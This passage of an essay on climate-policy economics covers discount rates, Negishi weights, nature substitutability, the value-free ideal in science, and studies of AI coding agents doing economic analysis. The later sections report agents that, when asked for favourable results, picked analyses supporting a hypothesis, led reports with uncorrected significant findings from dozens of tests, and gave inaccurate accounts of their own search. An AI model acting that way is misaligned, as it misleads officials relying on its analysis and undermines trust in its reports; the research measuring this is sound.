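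An analyst cannot represent such a person with a single η. Suppose that evidence on how people insure their houses persuades the analyst to raise η from 1 to 2. If people a century from now are three times as rich as we are, an extra dollar to them now counts for a ninth as much as a dollar to us, instead of a third. The evidence on insurance has therefore also changed her position on what we owe later generations.

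Some economists also raise η to give priority to people who are badly off. Kelleher criticises this practice in *The Social Cost of Carbon from Theory to Trump* because it conceals a further choice. When outcomes are uncertain, an analyst can give priority either to people whose prospects are poor or to people who end up badly off, and raising η does not settle which.

Economists can separate some of these attitudes. *Inequality and the Social Cost of Carbon* uses separate settings for aversion to inequality over time and aversion to inequality between regions. Its method includes the standard estimate and one that gives extra weight to poor regions as special cases, so a reader can see how much each kind of aversion contributes to the difference between them.

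### Regional weights that favour the rich

Models that divide the world into regions need a way to add up wellbeing across them. Many, including RICE, the regional version of DICE, use Negishi weights, which make an extra dollar count the same in a poor region as in a rich one, even though it is worth more to the poor.

Take two people with incomes of $40,000 and $4,000. If wellbeing is the logarithm of income (an η of 1), the value of an extra dollar is one divided by income, so it is worth ten times as much to the poorer person. Negishi weights are inversely proportional to the value of an extra dollar, so the richer person's wellbeing gets ten times the weight:

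| | Income of $40,000 | Income of $4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing from an extra dollar | 0.000025 | 0.00025 |
| Negishi weight | 10 | 1 |
| Weighted value of the dollar | 0.00025 | 0.00025 |

Under these weights, a flood that costs two people $400 each counts equally for both, although it takes 10 percent of one income and 1 percent of the other. Raising η, which expresses aversion to inequality, doesn't make the poorer person's loss count for more, because the richer person's weight rises to offset it. With η at 2, an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much to the poorer person, but the richer person's weight is also 100 times as large.

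The weights cancel η only between people alive at the same time. If average income rises tenfold over the next two centuries, the model still values a dollar then at ten cents today, even with δ at zero. Stanton (2010), in *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models*, calls this a contradiction. The principle that a dollar matters less to the rich reduces what we owe to richer descendants, but it does nothing for poor people today.

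Modellers used the weights partly because a solver that maximises total wellbeing would otherwise move capital from rich regions to poor ones until incomes were equal. Stanton quotes modellers who feared that climate change would then be "drowned by the vastly larger problem of underdevelopment". Negishi had also proved that maximising a suitably weighted sum finds the outcome of competitive markets, which is useful for forecasting. In RICE, the weights also produce the same carbon price everywhere, which minimises the total cost of cutting emissions.

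These reasons do not justify the weights in policy advice. As Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* on Stanton's article points out, a government that cannot redistribute income can still count everyone's wellbeing equally when it chooses among the remaining policies. In *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World*, Lang (2025) gave everyone's wellbeing equal weight in RICE, while ruling out transfers between countries and requiring a single global carbon price. The best carbon price in 2025 was about 15 percent higher than with Negishi weights.

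In theory, equal weights could have lowered the carbon price, because they give more importance to what poor countries pay for cutting emissions as well as to the damage they suffer. In RICE the damage matters more, mainly because Africa has the highest damage from an extra ton of emissions and the fastest population growth. When Lang let carbon prices differ between regions, rich countries paid more, poor countries paid less, and global emissions were 21 percent lower than with Negishi weights.

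A 15 percent change is small next to the tenfold change in carbon price that Nordhaus got by putting Stern's δ and η into DICE. Negishi weights matter more for who should pay. One of the remedies Stanton suggests is to publish results with and without the weights. DICE doesn't need them because it treats the world as a single region where everyone has the average income.

### Can goods replace lost nature?

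Most climate-economy models have a single consumption good, so a dollar's worth of lost coral reef and a dollar's worth of phones are interchangeable. If people become rich enough, more phones can always make up for the reef. Sterner and Persson argue in *An Even Sterner Review* that this assumption matters as much as the discount rate.

Their reasoning is about scarcity. Factories can keep producing more goods, but the supply of clean water or wild species stays the same or shrinks, so its value relative to goods should rise. They changed DICE so that wellbeing depends on goods (C) and on nature (E). The value of a unit of nature, measured in goods, is then

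p = k × (C/E)^(1/s)

where k is a constant and s, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily goods replace nature. Sterner and Persson set s to 0.5. If goods grow by 2 percent a year and nature stays constant, p rises by 4 percent a year, which exactly offsets a 4 percent discount rate. They also assumed that nature provides 10 percent of the value of today's consumption. By the time the supply of goods has quadrupled, its share is 31 percent.

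One study doubled the damage in DICE at 2.5 °C of warming, from about 1 percent of output to about 2 percent, to include harm to nature, and compared three runs. The first and third runs used an older Nordhaus setting in which δ starts at 3 percent and slowly falls.

| Run | Carbon dioxide in the air by 2100 | Warming |
|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus's δ, goods fully replace nature | over 600 parts per million | eventually above 3.5 °C |
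| Stern's δ, goods fully replace nature | just under 450 | close to 2 °C |
| Nordhaus's δ, goods only partly replace nature | about 450 | slightly above 2 °C, then falling |

Someone who accepts Nordhaus's pure time preference can therefore reach roughly Stern's climate target by changing an assumption that hardly featured in their dispute. But the effect almost disappeared when Sterner and Persson raised s to 1. Nature's share of total value then stays constant, so losing a given percentage of nature is always equivalent to losing the same percentage of consumption, much as in the standard model. When they kept s at 0.5 but doubled nature's initial share to 20 percent, emissions fell to zero by 2075.

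Sterner and Persson admit that good evidence on s is hard to find. Observation could provide some, since agronomists can measure how far farmers can do without wild pollinators. But two people who agree on all these facts may still disagree about whether greater wealth can compensate for the extinction of elephants. Setting s to 0.5 is a value choice too, though in their version of DICE anyone can see the number and change it.

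### How value choices escape notice

A technical label alone can hide a value choice. Stanton found that model descriptions usually present Negishi weights as a way to equalise the "shadow price of capital" across regions. Few readers without training in economics would realise that this means counting a rich person's wellbeing ten times as much as a poor person's. She thinks most users of the models have never heard of the weights.

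Other value choices persist as defaults, like the 2 percent discount rate in COBRA. An older example is the 5 percent significance threshold in statistics, which limits how often researchers mistake chance for a real effect. The acceptable error rate should depend on how much harm a mistake would do, but researchers use the same threshold for many different questions because earlier researchers did.

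When one parameter combines several judgements, as η does, it is difficult to tell which judgement produced a result. The RESPONSE study had a similar problem, because it attributed the effect of the whole discount rate to δ alone.

Calibrating a parameter to data hides a value choice. Kelleher reports that the US working group that set the first common cost of carbon dioxide in 2010 defended its highest discount rate, 5 percent, partly by pointing to credit card interest rates. An official who applied that rate to flooding in 2200 was relying partly on how people short of cash borrow, probably without knowing it. Kelleher also reports that Stern's team chose δ by ethical argument but took η from studies of consumer behaviour.

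An analyst can also make a value choice by leaving something out. Most cost-benefit studies count a dollar equally whoever gains or loses it. Sterner and Persson point out that this amounts to an η of zero among people alive today. The same studies apply a positive η when they discount benefits to richer descendants. Sterner and Persson find it suspicious that economists use a higher η mainly where it reduces what the present generation has to pay. Damage functions have similar gaps. The version of PAGE that Stern's team used left out losses from war and forced migration, and the original DICE counted the non-market effects of 2.5 °C of warming as a small net benefit.

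A modeller can hide a value choice without acting in bad faith, and the choice may still be a good one. The problem is that nobody debates it. Stern stated his δ and his reasons for it, so within weeks Dasgupta could work out what Stern's settings implied for saving, and Nordhaus could soon run them in DICE. Critics focused so heavily on Stern's ethics partly because he had stated them openly. Nordhaus published his settings too, but a reader who sees only that his discount rate "matches the market" may not realise that it involves an ethical choice.

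People on both sides of the climate policy debate complain about hidden values. Stanton wants the losses of poor countries to count for more. *What Is vs. What Should Be In Climate Policy*, from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, finds "hidden value judgments" behind the social cost of carbon, which the Biden administration had just set at $51 per ton of carbon dioxide.

### Can analysts leave the values to others?

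Many scientists and economists would like to supply the facts and leave value judgments to governments. Philosophers call a strong version of this the value-free ideal. It allows ethical and social values to influence what scientists study and how others use the results, but not how scientists gather and interpret evidence.

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, the philosopher Rudner (1953) argued that nobody can live up to this ideal. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists have to decide when it is strong enough to accept one. That decision depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is a value judgement. For example, we rightly demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

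Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should report probabilities and let others decide what to do, rather than accept or reject hypotheses themselves. In his example, a laboratory tests a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. A doctor wants to give it to children and a vet wants to give it to monkeys. Suppose the batch is 99 percent likely to be safe, and using a contaminated batch would be 1,000 times as bad for the children as using a safe one would be good, but only 10 times as bad for the monkeys. The doctor should then use a batch only if it is more than 99.9 percent likely to be safe, and the vet only if it is more than 91 percent likely, so only the vet should use this batch. If the laboratory just declared the vaccine safe or unsafe, it would mislead one of them.

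Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 99 percent has accepted the hypothesis that this is the probability, and so must have decided that the evidence for it is good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he counted this objection among the most serious difficulties for his view. His answer leaves unclear what a scientist is doing when she writes a number in a report.

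In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas shows how early value choices arise in research. In a study completed in 1978, researchers gave rats dioxin, a toxic chemical, and examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups examined the same slides and came to different conclusions about how many rats had cancer. Counting doubtful cases as tumours risks needless regulation, while not counting them risks leaving people exposed. Douglas thinks that scientists have to weigh these errors against each other, and that estimating the uncertainty only moves the judgement to an earlier step, where it is harder to see.

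Later philosophers applied the argument to policy advice. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's reasoning has faults but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments. Frank (2017), in *Ethics of the scientist qua policy advisor*, discusses how climate economists should represent a possible catastrophe whose probability is very uncertain. Leaving it out until the evidence improves could be a serious mistake, and so could including it on weak evidence.

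Jeffrey's view implies that an economist should forecast growth and damage and report how the advice depends on η, but leave the choice of η to the government. Weitzman's example trades 1 percent of output now for 5 percent in a century. With Stern's δ of 0.1 percent and growth of 1.3 percent, the trade is worthwhile if η is below about 2.2. With growth of 2 percent, η must be below about 1.8. A minister who knows how much inequality matters to her can then decide whether to make the trade. Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, supports such work by citing the economist Paul Samuelson, who thought economists could legitimately examine the consequences of value judgements they did not share.

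Rudner and Douglas would accept that the minister should choose η, but would say that the economist still makes value judgements. She must decide which growth forecasts to trust and whether to include a catastrophe. If the minister asks for evidence on η, she must also choose between data on insurance, taxes and saving, which may give different estimates. Setting η too high leaves too much damage to later generations, while setting it too low demands too much from people today for the sake of richer descendants. Douglas thinks the economist should consider both errors when deciding how much evidence is enough, and say openly how she weighed them.

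Jeffrey's division of labour works better for η than for the rat livers, because an economist can rerun the calculation with another η in minutes, while a minister cannot re-examine the slides. But the economist still decides which values to show. With growth of 1.3 percent, Weitzman's trade passes for every η from 1 to 2. If the economist extends the range to 3, the trade fails at the upper end, and the minister learns that her own view of inequality could change the decision.

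## How AI systems set value-laden assumptions in economic analysis

Economists now hand much of this work to AI systems. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) cites a survey from February and March 2026 in which 39 percent of economists regularly used coding agents, language models that write and run code. An economist can give such an agent a dataset and a question and get back a finished analysis, including settings that nobody discussed.

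### Where governments and modellers use AI

The US Department of Transportation plans to use Google's Gemini to draft regulations. ProPublica reports that the department wants to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. Its general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said Gemini should need no more than 20 minutes to write a draft. "We want good enough," he told colleagues, according to Undark (2026). *USDOT Plans on Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Write Regulations* (Auto Connected Car News, 2026) reports that staff at a December 2025 demonstration saw drafts that often lacked legally required text. Other agencies are building tools to sort public comments, and the Treasury has a tool that identifies regulations to rescind, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026).

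These tools mostly handle text. A major regulation also needs a cost-benefit analysis, which uses a discount rate. There seems to be no public record of a government letting a language model choose that rate or run DICE or PAGE.

Researchers have gone further in simulated economies, where they have let language models set policy. Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal (2026), in *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting*, put a language model in charge of policy in six macroeconomic simulators. Each turn, the model receives the state of the economy, picks an action within set limits, and gets a numerical reward for the result. The researchers want to judge policies by their simulated consequences, not by how sensible the model's explanation sounds. Karten, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Economist*, had a language model design taxes for up to 100 simulated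 workers. Its taxes produced more total welfare than those set by a standard formula from tax theory. In both studies, someone had to define the reward or the welfare total before the model could improve it.

The same is true of RICE-N, a version of Nordhaus's regional model in which each region is a separate learning program that negotiates with the others. These programs learn by trial and error and are not language models. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), nobody can prove that the result of this method is the best one, and a different random starting point can change the result.

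In trial-and-error learning, programmers also usually discount future rewards, multiplying them by a factor slightly below 1 for each step of delay. They often adjust this factor just to make training more stable. If the reward is wellbeing and each step lasts five years, a factor of 0.99 is equivalent to a δ of 0.2 percent a year, and a factor of 0.95 to a δ of 1 percent. The first is close to Stern's value and the second is the one Barrage and Nordhaus used in 2023, so a programmer could move from one to the other without considering the ethical question.

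Developers of AI systems for climate research have so far been cautious about policy. *ClimAgent* (2026), which presents an agent for analysing climate data, leaves the agent's use in high-stakes policy to future work. *Reflexive Evidence-Based Multimodal Learning for Clean Energy Transitions* (2025) presents a similar system for climate policy and notes that the system could not yet write scripts for complex simulations. Such technical limits are disappearing quickly. By mid-2026, coding agents were designing, programming and writing up whole statistical studies without help, and they could probably handle DICE, which is a small model.

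### Choices between money now and money later

Several teams have measured how language models trade off present against future payments. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 paid 1 to 60 months later. For each delay, they estimated the later sum that a model would choose as often as the immediate $1,000. If that sum is $1,500 after five years, for instance, a dollar in five years is worth about 67 cents now to the model.

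Mazeika and colleagues then compared how well two discount curves fitted the models' choices. An exponential curve has the same yearly discount rate at every delay, as in the Ramsey equation with constant growth. A hyperbolic curve has a rate that starts high and falls as the delay grows. The hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's choices closely, while the exponential curve fitted them poorly. Among models with consistent choices, the hyperbolic curve fitted better as model size increased. They conclude that these models place considerable weight on the future.

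That conclusion is too strong, because the shape of a curve doesn't show how steep it is. The experiment's longest delay is also only five years, while climate policy depends on discounting over much longer periods. Suppose a dollar received in five years is worth 67 cents today on both curves. A dollar received in a century is then worth 9 cents on the hyperbolic curve, equivalent to a constant rate of 2.4 percent, but only 0.03 cents on the exponential curve, where the rate stays at 8.1 percent.

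Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, tested 12 models on much smaller stakes, such as 19 cents now against 20 cents in four weeks. When told to be future-oriented or present-oriented, DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini changed their choices by nearly the maximum the test could measure. The other ten changed far less, and some, including GPT-4o, became less patient when told to think of the future. Two models gave the same answer in every trial. DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini also became more patient when told to act as a finance minister.

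The finance minister is the closest these experiments come to public policy, but he still chooses between sums of about 20 cents. The test is also far too coarse to distinguish Stern's discount rate from Nordhaus's. The most patient answer it can record is a discount factor of 0.95 over four weeks, or a discount rate of about 67 percent a year. At Stern's 1.4 percent and Nordhaus's 5.5 percent, the present values of 20 cents received in four weeks differ by less than a tenth of a cent.

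Many models may have no stable preference to measure. A consistent chooser should pick the later payment more often as the extra money increases and less often as the wait gets longer. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models, including several that reason step by step before answering, did not show this pattern. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) adds that the curves economists fit to human choices may not suit AI systems, and that researchers need to check whether a model's choices stay the same across contexts.

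### Why these choices do not reveal a public discount rate

Even a precise measurement of this kind would not show which discount rate a model would use in a public analysis. People's choices about money depend on what else they could do with it. Someone who can earn 5 percent at a bank should take $1,000 now rather than $1,200 in five years, because the $1,000 would grow to about $1,280. This is true even if she thinks δ should be zero. Her choice reflects the interest rate, so we can learn very little from it about how much the wellbeing of people in 2126 should count.

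A language model has no money of its own and no future expenses to save for, so it is even less clear what its choices between hypothetical payments represent. They may reflect the human choices described in its training data, or textbook exercises on interest rates.

A model that always picks the later payment could still use a 7 percent discount rate in an analysis for a US agency, because the official 2003 circular contains that number, and a model that prefers earlier payments could recommend 2 percent because it has processed the survey of economists by Drupp and colleagues. The payment experiments may help to predict how an AI system would manage someone's savings, but studies in which AI systems carried out whole analyses and made the open choices themselves are better evidence for policy analysis.

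### Many AI analysts, one dataset

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the same ten years of trading data for a large American share fund. Each copy worked alone and tested six hypotheses about the market, including one about whether trading volume had changed over time. Copies that measured volume in dollars found growth of about 6 percent a year, while those that counted shares found a decline of almost 5 percent. Both measures are reasonable, and the choice between them accounts for 95 percent of the variation in the answers about volume.

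The choice depended partly on which model the agent ran. Sixty of the 150 Claude agents counted shares, compared with 34 of 35 agents from OpenAI. To test another hypothesis, on market efficiency, 87 percent of the agents running Anthropic's Sonnet model used one kind of measure, while every agent running its Opus model used another. A ministry that used only one of these models might see little disagreement and mistake the result for a settled fact.

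Gao and Xiao also compared the agents with 164 human teams who had studied similar questions. The agents disagreed because of the same kinds of choices as the human teams, but they explored a narrower range. All 150 agents estimated a straight-line trend, and none used year-on-year changes, which 58 percent of the human teams preferred. The wording of the instructions may explain part of this difference.

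After the agents received written reviews from other AI agents, 42 percent changed their measure, but the spread of results stayed almost the same. When Gao and Xiao then showed them the five top-rated reports, results within some groups moved much closer together, apparently because the agents imitated what they read. For trading volume, 87 percent of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, and 68 percent of those that had used shares switched to dollars. Agreement among AI analysts who have read the same examples is therefore weak evidence that a setting is right. The published versions of DICE could easily serve as such examples for discount rates.

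Results can also vary between runs with identical instructions and settings. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found this when it tested six models on data analysis. It recommends running each analysis many times, with models from at least two companies.

### When the prompt takes a side

People who commission an analysis often have a view on the subject, and they may reveal it in their instructions. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, tested how much this matters in nearly 5,000 runs with four models and three datasets. Some prompts described the hypothesis as plausible or implausible, and others told the agent to look for support. Calling the hypothesis plausible made a modest difference. But agents encouraged to search hard for support endorsed the hypothesis 34 to 66 percentage points more often than agents with a sceptical prompt, depending on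 the dataset. An AI auditor rejected 57 percent of the runs with the most aggressive prompt and 23 percent of the neutral ones. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the gap in endorsement but did not close it.

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found a much larger effect of stated beliefs. They used survey data that dozens of human teams had already analysed to test whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. They gave each AI agent a short paragraph expressing a pro- or anti-immigration view and told it to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models and reported one. The gap between the two groups' average results was 72 percent as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views.

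According to the logs, the two groups got nearly identical results in the first round but interpreted them differently. One anti-immigration agent treated a negative estimate as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. A pro-immigration agent with almost the same estimate attributed it to other differences between countries and added controls. Neither step is a mistake. Across the whole study, which also covered three other questions, an AI reviewer found no major error in 86 percent of the final reports. Human experts checked 40 reports and passed 31.

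Newer models do not seem to respond to beliefs in this way. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment with corrected data. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model Miao and colleagues had used, 59 percent of the results were statistically significant in the direction of the assigned belief. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, none were. The design was the same, so the difference probably comes from the models. Findings about how AI analysts behave can therefore be out of date within months.

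Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, used the same immigration question to test the effects of beliefs and requests separately. They ran Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex 20 times each under every prompt. Telling the agents that they believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policy left their average estimates unchanged. With a neutral prompt, 2 of the 20 Claude Code runs concluded that the data supported the hypothesis, a share similar to that of human teams (8 of 72). The researchers then asked the agents to explore defensible methods and "select the results that most closely align with the hypothesis". Under this prompt, 18 of the 20 Claude Code runs supported the hypothesis, although their estimates hardly changed. The number of Codex runs supporting it rose only from 3 to 5.

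A request for a favourable answer thus seems more dangerous than a stated opinion, at least with some agents. The danger may be greater for discounting than for immigration. An agent can give a minister the answer he wants about a flood barrier without misrepresenting the evidence, because discount rates of 1.4 percent and 7 percent both have respectable defenders. A reviewer checking for methodological errors would have no reason to reject either rate.

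### What the agents disclosed

Gunsilius and colleagues tested disclosure with simulated data in which a treatment had no effect on any outcome, such as employment, earnings or health. They asked four agents for "one compelling, defensible finding". The agents typically reported running between 90 and 378 statistical tests. With 90 independent tests at the usual 5 percent threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is 99 percent, so it is no surprise that they found something. What matters is whether they warned the reader. A separate AI model checked the first 800 characters of each report:

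| Agent | Reports that led with a statistically significant result | Of these, openings that gave no reason for doubt | Of these, openings that included a corrected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | 85% | 7% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% | 70% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 31% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 35% | 10% |

Apart from GPT-6-Luna, the agents almost always corrected for the number of tests somewhere in the report, but an official who read only the opening paragraph would usually miss the correction. The two Claude models' reports were more open about this. For more than half of their significant findings, the opening stated that the result did not hold up.

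An agent's own account of its methods is not always reliable either. In a reanalysis of the immigration data, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its search for good results. Gunsilius and colleagues reran the model on many subsets of the data, and it was still 2.4 times as likely to choose its original analysis when that analysis gave a significant result. In a test on minimum-wage data, by contrast, Claude Sonnet 5.5 openly declined to lead with the most striking result in 97 percent of the reruns and nearly always chose the same analysis.

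In the study by Alizadeh and colleagues, Claude Code stated its standard of proof less often when the prompt asked for favourable results. With the neutral prompt, 11 of its 20 research plans stated in advance what would count as support for the hypothesis, and 10 of its conclusions cited such a rule. When the prompt asked for favourable results, 8 plans stated a rule and 2 conclusions cited one. Of the 12 runs without a rule in the plan, at least 10 found in favour of the hypothesis. Rudner thought scientists could not decide how much evidence is enough without making a value judgement, and in these runs the reader could not see how the agent had decided.

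Human researchers also leave important choices out of their papers. Gao and Xiao used AI agents to recheck ten published papers from a leading management journal. Most of the choices most capable of overturning a paper's conclusion did not appear in its text. Five of the papers included explicit claims of robustness that their own data did not support.

Climate economists set a higher standard for disclosing the discount rate, perhaps because Stern and Nordhaus argued about it so publicly. Rennels and colleagues, for example, give their δ and η and trace them to the survey by Drupp and colleagues. They also report a second run with a higher rate and mention Stern's settings as a possible third. An AI system that did the same would disclose its discounting at least as well as most published work discloses its main assumptions.

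### The experiment that is missing

No published study has asked AI systems to pick a social discount rate inside a policy model, though a direct test would be fairly simple. The evidence on payments is about a different question, and the studies of many AI analysts are about choices of data and statistical method.

Researchers could give an AI system a short brief from an unnamed government that asks whether to build a flood barrier but does not mention a discount rate. The barrier costs $100 million now and prevents $1 billion of damage in 100 years. It breaks even at a discount rate of 2.3 percent, the switching value. At 2 percent the avoided damage is worth $135 million and the barrier passes, while at 3 percent it is worth $50 million and the barrier fails. The verdict therefore depends on which of these two rates is used, and governments have used both in recent years.

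For each run, the researchers would record:

- the discount rate, and the δ, η and growth rate behind it if the system used them;
- whether the opening of the report tells the government that the rate involves a judgement about later generations, or just calls it standard;
- whether the report shows results for other rates, and whether those rates include some on each side of 2.3 percent;
- whether it states that the verdict would change.

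Some variations would show where the rate comes from. The researchers could supply a spreadsheet with the rate already set to 1.4 percent in half of the runs and 5.5 percent in the other half. If the systems mostly keep the rate they are given, they are adopting defaults, as many users of COBRA probably do. Other versions of the brief could name the UK Treasury, which has an official rate, or say that the minister cares about future generations or hopes the project will pass. The work on immigration suggests that her hope would matter more than her beliefs, but nobody knows whether that holds for discounting.

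The test also needs a project for which the discount rate is unimportant, such as a barrier with the same cost that prevents the same damage in ten years. Its benefits exceed its cost at any rate below 23 percent. A system that gives the same warning about both barriers is adding a routine caveat, which doesn't help a minister see when the decision depends on her own view of the future.

Twenty runs per version would be too few. Even if all 20 reports mentioned the choice, the true share that omit it could still be as high as 17 percent. If all of 100 reports mentioned it, that limit would fall to about 4 percent. Cost is hardly an obstacle, since the agents in the study by Miao and colleagues cost about $1.68 per run, so 1,000 runs would cost less than $2,000.

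A group of human economists should receive the same brief. The survey by Drupp and colleagues can't replace this group because it asked economists directly for a discount rate, so it doesn't show how many would have raised the issue unprompted. The researchers should report the spread of rates as well as the average. If every run used 3 percent and rejected the barrier, the result would look like a consensus, even though an equally careful analyst could have used 2 percent and approved it.

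## What an AI analyst should do when the discount rate is left open

Suppose a ministry asks an AI system whether to spend 1 billion now to avoid 5 billion of damage in 100 years. Both sums are adjusted for inflation, and the ministry hasn't given a discount rate. With continuous compounding at an annual rate r, the avoided damage is worth 5 × e^(−100r) billion today. The project therefore breaks even when r is ln(5)/100, or 1.61 percent a year. This break-even rate is called the switching value.

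| Discount rate | Value today of the avoided damage | Worth 1 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4% (Stern) | 1.23 billion | Yes |
| 2% (median of the economists surveyed) | 0.68 billion | No |
| 5.5% (Nordhaus in 2007) | 0.02 billion | No |

The system could use an official or professional rate, ask the ministry for one, report results for several rates, or choose the rate it considers right. Each option has a serious case for it, and a good analyst would probably combine some of them.

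### Use the official rate

An AI system that uses the government's discount rate adds no ethical view of its own to the advice. Ministers are responsible for that rate, the public can find out what it is, and voters can remove the people who chose it.

A common rate also keeps comparisons between projects fair. Suppose the ministry is considering a second project, which costs 1 billion and avoids 3 billion of damage in 50 years. It is better than the first at both 1.4 percent (1.49 billion against 1.23 billion) and 2 percent (1.10 billion against 0.68 billion). But if one copy of the system assesses the first project at 1.4 percent and another assesses the second at 2 percent, the first looks better. Using one rate for both prevents this mistake, whether or not the rate is right.

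The ministry may expect the analyst to use its official rate. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, asks Claude to respect implicit standards that a user might not think to mention, such as a programmer's wish to stay in the same programming language. An official discount rate is a similar standard for a finance ministry. OpenAI publishes a comparable document, the Model Spec. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI wants its models to follow relevant professional norms.

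However, conventions conflict, and governments change them. The US standard was 2 percent in 2024 and has been 3 and 7 percent since 2025. The ministry's project fails at all three rates, and also under the UK Treasury's declining schedule, which values the avoided damage at about 0.26 billion. But if the project avoided 10 billion of damage, the benefit would be worth 1.35 billion at 2 percent and 0.50 billion at 3 percent, so the change of government would have reversed the advice. Economists also disagree, and those surveyed by Drupp and colleagues recommended rates from 0 to 10 percent.

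A defender of official rates can reply that the system should use the rate that currently applies to this ministry and cite its source. If an elected government changes the rate, the advice should change too. This is a good reply when there is exactly one official rate and officials designed it for such long periods. It doesn't help a ministry that has no official rate, or one whose guidance requires two rates that give opposite answers.

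Even when there is a clear official rate, the system should present the result at that rate first and then include the others. The official who asked may not know that the rate involves a judgement about later generations, or that this project would pass at a slightly lower rate, so the system should disclose both.

### Ask the ministry

The ministry will have to justify the billion, and asking a question takes very little effort by comparison. In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, since replaced, OpenAI (2025) told its models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about a user's goals and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate. OpenAI also compares an AI agent to a consultant who works within a scope agreed with the client, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). A careful consultant would ask about the discount rate before starting a hundred-year appraisal.

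Officials asked to choose a rate of pure time preference (δ) may not know what to answer, and will probably have their staff look up a number. Even people who understand the parameter have reason to be careful. Tjalling Koopmans, one of the economists who derived the additive welfare formula from axioms, warned in the 1960s against fixing δ before seeing what it implies. He thought the problem of how much to save for later generations was too unfamiliar for anyone to choose comfortably in advance. Few people would guess, for example, that Stern's values of 0.1 percent for δ and 1 for η can require a society to save 97.5 percent of its income.

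Koopmans's warning is a reason to ask about consequences instead of parameters. The system could show the minister how much damage a project costing 1 billion would have to avoid at each rate:

| Discount rate | Damage in 10 years | Damage in 50 years | Damage in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 1.15 billion | 2.0 billion | 4.1 billion |
| 2% | 1.22 billion | 2.7 billion | 7.4 billion |
| 5.5% | 1.73 billion | 15.6 billion | 245 billion |

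She can respond to this table without knowing what δ is. If she would refuse to spend 1 billion now to avoid 5 billion of damage in a century, but thinks it absurd to require 245 billion of avoided damage before spending it, her discount rate for that period is between 1.61 and 5.5 percent.

The last column alone would only restate the ministry's question. The nearer dates help because the minister may have firmer views about them. If she would spend a billion to avoid damage in 50 years only when that damage exceeds 2.7 billion, she is in effect using a discount rate of 2 percent. She would then need a reason to use a lower rate over longer periods to approve the hundred-year project. Uncertainty about growth is one such reason, and the system could explain it and others before she decides.

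Her answers may still depend on how the system asks. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, cites a review of 41 studies that found people's discount rates ranged from −6 percent to infinity. Later gains count for more than present ones at −6 percent and for nothing at infinity. Some of the variation arose because the studies asked about different things, such as money or health, but much of it apparently came from how they measured the rates. An AI system that chooses the questions can therefore influence the answer unintentionally. It can limit this influence by asking in two or three ways, pointing out any contradictions and recording the questions in its report.

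A system might instead use a prediction of what the minister would say after careful thought, but OpenAI's current Model Spec rules this out. According to the passage Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, models may raise considerations that could change a user's mind, but should not treat a prediction of what the user might eventually decide as a decision already made. Baum gives another reason for caution, which is that what someone would want on reflection depends on how long she reflects and whether she does so alone or in a group. Whoever runs the prediction has to choose those conditions for her.

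### Hundreds of settings

A ministry would soon stop reading if asked about every setting in a climate-economy model, so the system should ask only about value choices that could change the verdict. If the 5 billion of damage were due in ten years, the switching value would be 16 percent, and the system could leave the discount rate out of its questions. If the project avoided only 1.5 billion of damage a century from now, it would fail at any rate above 0.41 percent, and the system would again have little reason to ask about the rate.

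Testing settings one at a time can miss combinations that change the result. At 1.4 percent, the ministry's project still passes if the damage estimate falls from 5 to 4.3 billion, because the benefit is worth 1.06 billion. It also barely passes if the damage stays at 5 billion and the rate rises to 1.6 percent. If both change, the benefit is worth only 0.87 billion and the project fails. A model with 100 settings has 4,950 pairs. An AI system can test every pair in a small model like DICE with a modest amount of computing, but somebody still has to choose how far to move each setting.

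Small risks also add up. If each of 100 settings independently had a 1 percent chance of reversing the verdict, the chance that at least one would reverse it would be 63 percent. An analyst who dismisses every setting as unlikely to matter may therefore be right about each one and still give advice that depends on an unexamined choice.

### Report where the verdict changes

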